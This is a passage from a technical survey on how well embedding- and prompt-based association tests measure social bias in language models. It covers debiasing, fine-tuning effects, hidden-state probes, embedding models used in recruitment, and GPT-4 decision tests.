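When the test used toxic words instead of the usual ones, eight of its nine correlations with toxicity and hate speech rose, and the ninth stayed the same. For sentiment, the usual words gave stronger correlations on gender and race. One would expect this pattern if mismatched words had been hiding a real link.

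The toxic words came from the toxicity classifier's own data set, yet the correlations for gender and race were only 0.04 and 0.08 for that classifier. The highest correlation, 0.91, was for generated text, which involves no fine-tuning for a classification task. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the link, although a correlation based on 12 models and two gender groups needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

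The log probability score did somewhat better than CEAT except on religion, where all four of its correlations were negative. Cao and colleagues suggest that the score fits generated text better because models also generate text from probabilities. StereoSet scores did not correlate significantly with stereotypes in the generated text. For race, the correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when both measures covered the same groups, and to 0.02 when the models continued StereoSet's own sentences, but neither value is distinguishable from zero.

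Extrinsic scores can be unstable too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five sentence openings about Islam. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the comparison lacked models with deliberately varied levels of bias. The models also differ in size and training text, and either could affect both kinds of score.

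### What fine-tuning adds

Comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of pre-training (general training on large amounts of text) from those of fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) therefore changed a single model, RoBERTa, before fine-tuning it for two tasks.

The first task was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. For each of 28 occupations, the study compared how often the classifier was right about people who use "she" and people who use "he". It measured the model's bias before fine-tuning with a version of the log probability score for the same occupations. The second task was to detect toxic comments. For each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", the study compared how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned the term with how negative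 RoBERTa's own predictions were in templates about that group.

In the unmodified model, the scores before fine-tuning predicted bias afterwards, with correlations of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues then replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, which contain no stereotypes. After fine-tuning, the biographies classifier had almost the same pattern of bias as before, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions, so it must have learned this pattern from the biographies. For the toxicity classifier, the correlation was 0.64, but starting from random weights cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

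Steed and colleagues then used a regression to compare the influence of the model's bias before fine-tuning with that of the fine-tuning data. For occupations, a 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's relative success rate. A change of 0.3 in the log probability score, about as much as debiasing changed it for nurses, was associated with a difference of only 0.5%, opposite to the expected direction. The model's bias before fine-tuning mattered more for toxicity than for occupations. A typical increase in negative predictions about a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, while a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data was associated with 6.3% more.

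The regression doesn't prove that the gender balance of the biographies causes the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the biases hardly changed. They think the balance is only a proxy for how the biographies describe women and men. But when Orgad and colleagues balanced data from the same collection by discarding biographies, one measure of bias fell by more than half. Their biographies still had pronouns, so balancing may mainly have kept the classifier from relying on them.

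The best evidence that bias from pre-training can carry over to an application comes from removing identity terms from the toxicity data used for fine-tuning. The pre-trained model's biases after this removal correlated at 0.93 with its biases when the terms were included. Without pre-training, the correlation was only 0.09. The pre-trained classifier also labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. Fine-tuning data can override what a model learned earlier, but the earlier associations remain if the data contain nothing about a group.

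Changes made before fine-tuning can also last. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) first trained a model on one task with an added objective that reduced bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. They tested this on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference, and consider the approach promising. Steed and colleagues did not succeed with a debiasing method that subtracts a gender direction from the vectors. At every strength they tried, the classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Training against bias changes much more of the model than subtracting a direction does, which could explain the difference.

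### What a lower score after debiasing means

Even for static vectors, a debiasing method can remove the bias that a test measures and leave most of the rest. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods that define a word's gender bias by its inner product with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". One method removes this gender component from trained word2vec vectors. The other trains GloVe so that most of the gender information ends up in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

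Removing the direction that separates "he" from "she" can leave other gender associations in word vectors, as a made-up example with two coordinates shows. Let "he" be (1, 0), "she" (−1, 0), "nurse" (−0.6, 0.8), "Amy" (−0.8, 0.6) and "John" (0.8, −0.6). "Nurse" has a cosine of −0.6 with "he" and 0.6 with "she". Setting the first coordinate of "nurse" and the names to zero makes both cosines 0, so a test with pronouns finds no bias. But "nurse" now has a cosine of 1 with "Amy" and −1 with "John", because the second coordinate also separates the names.

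Gonen and Goldberg found the same effect in real embeddings. They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before debiasing and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy for the first debiasing method and 85.6% for the second, compared with about 50% by chance. For example, "nurse" still lies near "receptionist" and "caregiver", even if it no longer lies closer to female pronouns. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

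WEAT's results depended on which words represented gender. The debiasing methods worked well on explicitly gendered words such as "girl" and "brother", so Gonen and Goldberg used first names instead. With names, all three gender tests were still significant at the 5% level for both methods. Some of the remaining similarity between words is unavoidable, since "nurse" and "caregiver" are related in meaning whatever their gender associations. But a CV filter could still use such similarities to favour men, even if the CVs contained no pronouns.

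Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, applied the same idea to sentence encoders. Their method, Sent-Debias, takes ordinary sentences with words like "he" or "man", makes copies with the gender swapped, and finds the main directions that distinguish the two versions. It then subtracts each sentence vector's projection onto these directions:

debiased h = h − sum of (h · vⱼ) × vⱼ over the directions vⱼ

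where every vⱼ has length 1. Liang and colleagues measured success with SEAT. On the test of male and female names with career and family, BERT's effect size went from 0.477 to −0.096. But the same table also lists a BERT that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Its score was already 0.036 before debiasing, and Sent-Debias moved it to −0.109, which is further from zero. Fine-tuning on film reviews had thus lowered the score about as much as debiasing did, although nobody designed it to remove gender bias. If SEAT were a reliable sign of bias, a film-review classifier would be a good debiasing method.

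In their survey, Meade and colleagues applied several debiasing methods to the same models and compared SEAT with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Two of the methods, counterfactual augmentation and dropout, train the model further on Wikipedia. Counterfactual augmentation adds sentences with the gender words swapped, and dropout switches off more of the network at random during training. Iterative projection trains a classifier to detect gender, removes the directions it uses, and repeats. The SEAT column gives the average absolute effect size over six gender tests, where 0 is ideal, and the other columns give percentages for gender, where 50 is ideal.

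| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 |
| BERT, counterfactual augmentation | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 |
| BERT, dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 |
| BERT, iterative projection | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 |
| BERT, Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 |
| GPT-2, counterfactual augmentation | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 |
| GPT-2, dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 |
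| GPT-2, iterative projection | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 |
| GPT-2, Sent-Debias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 |

Iterative projection scored best on all three measures for BERT, but no method did for GPT-2. Sent-Debias gave GPT-2 the lowest StereoSet score but more than doubled its SEAT score. Even the low StereoSet score may not mean less bias, because Sent-Debias also made GPT-2 much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 30 to 65.

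The GPT-2 results for augmentation and dropout are also suspiciously similar. The two models' scores differ by at most 0.032 on each of the six SEAT tests, although only one of the models had trained on gender-swapped sentences. Both methods also lowered GPT-2's average scores for race and religion to nearly the same values (0.139 and 0.162 for race, 0.138 and 0.134 for religion). The further training on Wikipedia probably caused most of these changes. It is hard to credit or blame either method without a control model that had the same further training but no debiasing.

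Meade and colleagues found that debiasing had little effect on how well models performed on ordinary language tasks after fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed. If so, the model could relearn gender associations in the same way. They did not test whether any debiasing method reduced harm in an application.

### How easily gender can be read from the vectors

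Orgad and colleagues debiased the fine-tuning data, checked whether the application became fairer, and then looked for changes in the model's vectors. They compared CEAT with gender extractability, which measures how easily a classifier can learn to predict gender from the vectors.

Extractability is measured by training a classifier to predict gender from the vectors, using growing portions of the data and testing it each time on examples it hasn't seen yet. The better its predictions, the fewer bits it takes to record the true genders. The score is the number of bits needed without the vectors divided by the number needed with them, so a score of 4 means that the vectors cut the bits to a quarter.

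The table shows the results for predicting occupations from biographies with RoBERTa. Task bias is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender gap in the model's success rate and the share of women. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues froze the language model and retrained only its final classification layer on the original data.

| Fine-tuning data | Extractability | CEAT | Task bias | Task bias after retraining |
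|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding biographies seemed to work best, but most of the bias returned when the final layer was trained again. The language model's vectors still contained the gender information, and only the final layer had stopped using it. Extractability was barely lower than in the original model, which was an early sign that the information remained. CEAT scores did not distinguish the four models.

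On coreference, extractability explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 25% for CEAT. After retraining, the figures were 71% and 0.5%. But in the occupation experiment, extractability explained only 5% of the variation in task bias before retraining and 30% after, so it isn't a dependable predictor either.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours extractability, which they measured on the same data as the application's bias, while CEAT used unrelated sentences from Reddit. Extractability also differs from bias, because gender can be extracted from a model that has learned no stereotypes. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61 on the biographies, more than the fine-tuned model's 4.12, because the biographies mention gender openly and even a random network preserves some of that information. Extractability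 therefore measures the gender information an application could use, which makes it a helpful warning for anyone planning to reuse a "debiased" model for another task.

### Invalid test or hidden link

The weak correlations have two main explanations. The first is that association tests are invalid. Their scores should then fail to predict an application's bias whatever words the researcher uses and however little fine-tuning there is, though other measures of the same vectors might still succeed. The second is that mismatched words and fine-tuning hide a real link. Correlations should then rise when the test and the application are scored on the same bias. They should also be higher when the fine-tuning data contain little about the groups being tested, because the application has to rely on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

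For static vectors, the coreference results are strong evidence that the tests measure something relevant, because changing the words could not otherwise have brought the result to 0.91. But better matching made little difference in the hate speech results, so the link between test scores and application bias seems to depend on how directly an application uses the associations being tested.

The evidence for a hidden link is weaker for contextual models. CEAT's correlations with toxicity rose with better words, and pre-trained associations clearly affected the toxicity classifier when its data lacked the identity terms, but neither result shows that a cosine-based score reliably predicts the effect. The comparison with extractability suggests that CEAT misses information the vectors contain, although the difference in data could partly explain this. In Schröder and colleagues' experiments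 with implanted biases, cosine scores also missed much of the racial and religious bias that BERT's predictions revealed. Mismatched words and fine-tuning cannot explain that failure, because the researchers knew which bias to look for and tested the model directly.

Measurement error also lowers correlations. In the standard formula from psychology, the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 is observed as 0.3. Since the intrinsic tests often disagree with one another, some of the low correlations may understate the true ones.

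The bias measured in an application also depends on the test set. Orgad and Belinkov tested one occupation classifier on two versions of the same test set. In the original version, the gender gap in precision correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in each occupation. When they balanced the test set by discarding some biographies, the correlation was −0.89, so no intrinsic score could predict both results.

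Better matching would therefore make the tests more valid but not necessarily more useful. To match the words for hate speech, Katô and Miyao needed tweets labelled for hatefulness and group. A developer who has such data can measure the application's bias directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also point out that finding a combination of word lists, embedding and debiasing method that predicts bias in a given task may take as much work as building the application and testing it.

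## Applying embedding tests to the hidden states of generative models

A developer can measure a CV filter's bias directly, but a general-purpose generative model has no single task to measure, since the same model may screen applicants at one company and mark essays at another. A test on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes, one for every token at every layer, would therefore be useful if its results held across tasks.

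### What changes in a next-token model

A next-token model processes text from left to right, so a word's vector reflects only that word and the words before it. If a researcher puts names into SEAT's templates and takes each name's own vector, "Aisha is here" and "Aisha is there" give the same vector because the name comes first in both. The second template adds only an exact copy, but SEAT's permutation test counts it as a new observation. The last token's vector reflects the whole sentence, but in these templates it is the vector for "here" or "there" rather than for the name.

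The last layers pose a different problem because the model computes its prediction from the final layer's vector, so training shapes that vector to represent what comes next. After "This is a nurse", the next token might be a full stop or "who", and the final vector for "nurse" only has to keep as much of the word's meaning as helps predict that token. Earlier layers may work better, but there are many to choose from. The Llama and Mistral models in recent studies have 32 layers. With three common ways of getting one vector per sentence (the average over tokens, the maximum or the last token), a researcher could compute 96 scores for one test on one model. Names that the model splits into several pieces add another choice.

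Researchers often use the final layer anyway. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) uses it when running SEAT on large language models as a comparison for its own method. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, so its score is the difference between mean associations. Unlike the usual effect size d, this score shrinks when a model's cosines are close together, so a model could look less biased only because its vectors point in similar directions.

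The hidden states of many commercial models are not public. The generative models in the studies below have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

Chatbots also receive further training to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which may change what they write without changing their associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models showed little bias on explicit questions but still sorted words along stereotypical lines. That evidence comes from the models' answers, not their hidden states. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that internal associations often differ from behaviour. A test on hidden states might therefore detect either a bias that polite answers conceal or an association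 that never affects an answer, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

### Splitting the effect size into its parts

WEAT's effect size combines four sets of cosines into one number, which can hide where a result comes from. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, introduced a multilevel test that also reports the parts:

- Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
- Level 2 gives each target set its own effect size, without reference to the other set.
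- Level 3 lists the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set.

For Level 2, let u(T, a) be the average cosine between an attribute word a and all the words in target set T. The effect size is

d(T) = [mean of u(T, a) over A − mean of u(T, b) over B] / standard deviation of u(T, x) over all attribute words x

On the GloVe vectors from 2017, young and old people's names are both significantly associated with pleasantness at Level 2 (1.09 for young names and 0.94 for old ones), although the test's WEAT effect size of 1.21 seems to mean that young names are pleasant and old names unpleasant. Of the ten original tests, only flowers/insects and instruments/weapons have target sets with significant associations in opposite directions, and neither test is about social groups.

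Wolfe and colleagues then applied the test to the top layer of GPT-2, using the template "This is ___". The table compares the smallest version (124 million parameters) with the largest (1.5 billion). The last two columns give mean cosines in the largest version with the first attribute (such as pleasant or career words) and the second (such as unpleasant or family words). An asterisk marks a significant effect.

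| Test | d, smallest GPT-2 | d, largest GPT-2 | Cosines of first target set | Cosines of second target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasantness | 0.42 | 1.65* | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasantness | −0.20 | 0.95* | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| European/African American names, pleasantness | 0.23 | 0.91* | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 0.08 | 1.17* | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
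| Mathematics/arts, male/female terms | −0.17 | 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | −1.20* | 1.52* | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasantness | −0.44 | 1.27* | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

In the smallest GPT-2, all the mean cosines lie between 0.97 and 0.99, which Wolfe and colleagues treat as a reason not to rely on its effect sizes. High cosines alone don't prove the scores wrong, because a constant added to every cosine cancels out of the effect size d. The model's failure on both control tests, flowers and instruments, is stronger evidence against the scores. Its low scores for race and gender are therefore as uninformative as GPT-2's low CEAT scores.

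The largest GPT-2 passes both controls with the same layer and template, so next-token training doesn't in itself make the test useless. But the differences behind its effect sizes are tiny. On the career test, where the effect size is 1.17, both men's and women's names are closer to family words than to career words, by about 0.04 in cosine similarity for men and 0.05 for women. These cosines show only that the model links men's names slightly less closely with family than women's names, though someone who read only "d = 1.17" would probably conclude that it links men with careers. In the smallest GPT-2, both groups of names are closer to career words instead.

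### Reading pleasantness layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues, whose valence axis matched human ratings of single words well, also used it to study what happens inside a chatbot when a prompt tells it to reconsider. They used the same four models and proceeded in four steps:

1. Give the model a phrase that describes a person by twelve traits, such as "white" or "black" and "smart" or "stupid". Ask whether the phrase fits common expectations, contradicts them or cannot be evaluated.
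2. Ask the model to reconsider without relying on stereotypes, and repeat the phrase.
3. In every layer, project the vector for "person" onto the valence axis.
4. Compare the projections before and after the request.

They use the variance across all phrases to summarise the projections overall, and the usual effect size for a single trait, such as "white" against "black".

Averaged over three versions of the request, the overall variance fell by 73% in Mistral, 77% in Llama-3, 86% in Qwen2.5 and 88% in Llama-3.1. It began to fall in the middle-to-deep layers. When Zhang and colleagues disabled single layers near that point, the final variance hardly changed, so no single layer seems to be responsible for the drop.

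They interpret the lower variance as a reduction in bias, but part of it probably has other causes. The variance still fell by 55% to 82% with a version of the request that gave no guidance about avoiding bias. The extra text before the repeated phrase may have made the vectors for "person" more alike whatever the request. The variance also includes traits such as "stupid" and "ignorant", which are negative but don't imply prejudice against a social group.

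The effect sizes for single traits give much weaker support. Their absolute values fell in 53% of cases for Llama-3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, with the other two models in between, while random changes would lower about half of them. The two measures can disagree because only variance depends on the scale of the projections. Halving every projection, for example, cuts the variance by 75% but leaves each effect size unchanged. Much of the large fall in variance could therefore be a change of scale that leaves the groups as far apart as before, relative to the spread.

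Some biases grew in all four models after they were asked to avoid stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Llama-3. Among the phrases it had first judged contrary to common expectations, it changed its answer to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those with "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual". Asking a chatbot to avoid stereotypes can thus create a new difference in how it treats two groups.

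### Comparing a model with its earlier version

In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) adapted SEAT to test whether fine-tuning has made a model more biased. They compared a fine-tuned model with its original, using sentences about social groups and sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable". For each sentence, they averaged the final layer's vectors over all tokens.

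Fine-tuning changes the geometry of the vectors, so a SEAT score can change even if the associations don't. Jeliński and colleagues therefore represent each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 neutral anchor sentences. If a sentence has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 with three anchors, its new vector is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The original and fine-tuned models use the same anchors, so each entry means the same thing in both. The score for a group is its average distance from the negative sentences minus its average distance from the positive ones. A lower score after fine-tuning means the group has moved towards the negative sentences relative to the positive ones.

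To obtain models with different amounts of bias, they fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma separately on harmless and harmful data, then mixed the weights of each model's two versions in five proportions. They compared the change in their score with the change in the model's output on three benchmarks for harmful answers, agreement with stereotypes and toxic text about particular groups. The three models, three benchmarks and two fine-tuning methods gave 18 comparisons, of which 15 showed a significant correlation in the expected direction. The strongest was −0.84, for Llama and agreement with stereotypes. Gemma, the smallest model, had the weakest results.

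The table shows how well four methods identified the Llama versions that had become more biased. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen case that became more biased above a randomly chosen case that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC, harmful answers | AUC, agreement with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between anchor-based vectors | 0.96 | 0.95 |
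| SEAT-style score | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SEAT-style score after rotating one model's vectors to match the other's | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Amount of change in the vectors, in any direction | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The SEAT-style score carries some information about the output of a modern generative model, but the last method, which measures only how much the vectors have changed, did as well or better. In this experiment, models that had changed a lot had usually trained on harmful data, so SEAT may have detected the retraining more than the bias.

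The anchor-based method did better than both, but it may have a similar weakness. Its score, unlike WEAT's, has no comparison group, so if training on harmful data makes a model more negative about people in general, the score will fall for every group even if the model treats them all alike. Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 versions of Llama on data with different shares of harmful examples. The score's correlation with how much the models agreed with stereotypes was −0.87, but nearly all of the change came between 0% and 10% harmful data. They conclude that the method detects an increase in a model's overall bias, but not which groups it affects. They also could not rule out that it partly measures how readily a model refuses to answer.

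The method takes about three minutes per model, while the benchmarks take from 9 minutes to more than two and a half hours. That makes it practical for a first check after fine-tuning, but it requires the hidden states of both models and can't be used to evaluate a model without a reference model.

### Linear probes and sentences that name no group

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as the gender of the person it describes, from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. The probe learns from labelled examples which dimensions matter, whereas cosine tests give every dimension a fixed role. Probes therefore avoid some of the problems with cosine similarity, but their results depend on the examples used to train them.

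Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied linear bias probes on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2, using hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over tokens. They wrote 340 pairs of sentences for each of gender, race, religion and age. The sentences in a pair differed only in a group marker, such as "man" or "woman". They also wrote sentences that mentioned no group and labeled them at random.

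The AUC was 1.000 for all six models and all four attributes when every sentence had a marker. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of 300 sentences had one, and to 0.55 in a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer markers.

Hai and Li derive the highest AUC that any linear probe can reach. Let α be the share of sentences with a marker, let s be the distance between the two groups' mean vectors in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then

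maximum AUC = α² × Φ(s / √2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s / (2√2)) + (1 − α)² / 2

The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, one does, or neither does. In their models, s was at least 8, so both values of Φ are almost 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − α)² / 2, which is 0.755 at α = 0.3. The remaining errors come from pairs of sentences without markers, which the probe can only rank by guessing.

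The neutral sentences had random labels that no method could have predicted, so the lower AUC doesn't mean that the models encode less about gender in realistic text. With 50 sentences per group, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.058, so 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 300 sentences, Hai and Li calculate that even the best probe needs markers in about 5% to 6% of them to have a 50% chance of detecting anything. Below that level, an auditor who gets a null result should report that the data were insufficient, not that the model is unbiased.

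Neutral text can't explain a null result on WEAT or SEAT, because their target lists consist entirely of names and group words, which makes α equal to 1. The cause may instead be too few words or a poor choice of vector.

Hai and Li suggest that intrinsic scores predict behaviour poorly partly because the test sentences are marked, while most real text is unmarked. That may be true of some applications, but it can't explain the weak results on WinoBias, where every sentence contains a gendered pronoun.

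Like high extractability, a perfect AUC on sentences with gender markers is not in itself evidence of bias. Hai and Li came closer to what WEAT measures when they applied a probe trained only on such sentences to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations. The probe separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, with the highest value for Qwen2.5. The direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" thus also partly separates occupations by stereotype, though 16 occupations are a small sample.

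When Hai and Li had a language model rewrite the template sentences in more natural wording, the measured distance between the groups fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen2.5 it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. SEAT's templates may inflate differences in the same way. Hai and Li also compared all the layers of the smallest GPT-2 and of BERT. With 30% marked sentences, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer raised the AUC by 0.9 to 6 percentage points. The best layer was often one of the first two, probably because early layers still represent the individual words closely. An association between a name and a career might be clearest in a different layer, so each test needs its own comparison of layers.

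### Text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector. Many recent ones start as generative models, which developers then train further so that the vectors of related texts have high cosine similarity. A search engine can use this similarity to rank documents against a query, and a recruitment system can use it to rank CVs against a job advertisement. Companies that sell these models have to give customers the vectors, so outsiders can test the models even when they can't see a chatbot's hidden states.

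Wolfe and colleagues argue that bias necessarily carries over to a system that uses the cosines directly. The case for WEAT is strongest for such systems, but only if the test compares the kinds of text that they compare. A low cosine between a name and the word "pleasant" does not show that a two-page CV with that name will rank lower. Small changes in wording can also reverse the result. In CLIP, a model that labels images by their cosines with text, the effect size for white and Black faces and pleasantness was 1.05 with single words and −1.20 with "a picture that brings to mind" before each word. Both results were significant, although none of the four mean cosines changed by more than about 0.01.

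Names can strongly influence these cosines. *What is in a name?* (2025) compares a story with two variants, one with the same plot but different names and one with the same name but the opposite meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small gave the same-plot variant a cosine of 0.755 and the same-name variant 0.826. The larger version gave 0.741 and 0.808. A name can therefore outweigh the content of a text, so differences between groups of names could affect search results. However, one story can't establish how common this is, and higher scores for matching names are not a prejudice against any group.

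The most direct measurements are in recruitment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran WEAT on embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families to test whether the language of job postings is associated with gender, and found effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. They use these scores to support their finding that chatbots recommend women less strongly for jobs advertised in competitive language. The support is limited because an embedding model and a chatbot from the same family are different models. Also, in their main set of postings, the competitive ones had titles such as "Regional Director" while the cooperative ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator", so the association could come from the jobs as much as from the wording.

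*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) measures bias in embedding models for recruitment without WEAT's attribute words. It uses 99,000 biographies from 28 professions and computes the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, counting a higher average as less bias. This measure has no baseline, so it favours any model whose vectors all point in similar directions. Suppose one model gives an average of 0.80 between men and women and 0.85 between men and other men, while another gives 0.60 for both. Only the first model separates the genders, but it would count as less biased. Subtracting the average similarity within each gender would correct this.

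WEAT's effect size, d, has the opposite weakness here, because it removes the scale that determines a ranking. If changing the name on a CV lowers its cosine with a job advertisement by 0.005, the applicant drops about five places when the cosines of neighbouring CVs differ by 0.001, but the ranking usually stays the same when they differ by 0.02. d could be identical in both cases. The raw cosines that ML-EAT reports at Level 3 are more useful for this purpose, and counting changes in the ranking is better still. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2024 audit of this kind by Wilson and Caliskan, in which embedding-based CV searches favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men the most.

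## Association tests by prompt, and whether they foretell a model's decisions

Outsiders who can't see a chatbot's hidden states or word probabilities have to measure its bias from the text it writes. Direct questions about stereotypes reveal little. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions in one common benchmark by saying it had too little information. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and introduces two less direct tests. The LLM Word Association Test turns WEAT into a prompt, and the LLM Relative Decision Test has the model make a decision on the same theme.

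### The prompt and its score

The prompt contains a shuffled list of words and tells the model to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. Half of the words fit a stereotype about Julia's group (such as "wedding") and half fit one about Ben's (such as "office"). Let a and b be the two names, A and B the attribute words that stereotypes link with them, and N(a, A) the number of words in A that the model pairs with a. The score is

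score = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

It is 1 when every pairing follows the stereotype, −1 when every pairing goes against it, and 0 when the pairings are balanced.

In one example, GPT-4 divided seven humanities subjects and seven sciences between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities plus biology and chemistry, and "boy" five sciences plus philosophy and history, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. One reply like this is weak evidence, because random choices for 14 words would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Bai and colleagues therefore average over many replies. In another example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which scores 1.

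The printed formula divides by the number of words that each name receives, but an example in the paper divides by the length of each word list. In that example, the model writes "Julia" after three of seven wedding words and "Ben" after six of seven office words, which gives 0.29, whereas the printed formula would give 0.35. The two versions agree when the model uses both names equally often. If it writes "Julia" only after "wedding" and "Ben" after the other 13 words, the printed formula gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54 and the other version gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14. If it writes "Ben" every time, the printed formula divides by zero. Comparing scores between studies therefore requires checking which version the code uses.

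The prompt-based test keeps WEAT's four word sets and still measures only relative associations. It doesn't use vectors, so it avoids the choice of layer, the pooling of tokens and the doubts about cosine similarity. But it adds the assumption that the name a model writes after a word reflects an association and not just an attempt to complete an odd task.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2, and Alpaca, a small model based on Llama. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average score was significantly above 0. With so many prompts, even a small bias can be significant, but the reported t-value of 76.39 implies that the average was about 0.4 standard deviations above 0. Of the 21 stereotypes, 19 showed a bias, although for sexual orientation it favoured gay people.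 The strongest racial associations linked "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

### From associations to decisions

In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two options. In one prompt, Julia and Ben are a married couple who will lead workshops on weddings and on management, and the model suggests who should lead which. In another, it matches a Black and a white candidate with jobs as a secretary and an executive. A decision counts as 1 if it disadvantages the marginalised group and 0 if it does the reverse, so an unbiased model should average 0.5.

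Nineteen of the 21 topics again showed a bias. The reported t-value implies that about 61% of the decisions went against the marginalised group. That figure excludes refusals, which made up about 20% of the replies to the decision prompts and none of the replies to the word lists. If refusals count as a third outcome, roughly 49% of the replies disadvantaged the marginalised group, 31% did the reverse and 20% did neither. Refusals were most common for guilt and weapons, two of the topics with the strongest racial associations. On these topics a strong association often led to no decision, which an analysis that excludes refusals can't detect.

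Bai and colleagues linked the two tests in GPT-4 by fitting a logistic regression that predicts each decision from the association score. The coefficient was 0.986, so raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. This would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. A rise of 0.43, the score in the science example, would raise it to about 60%.

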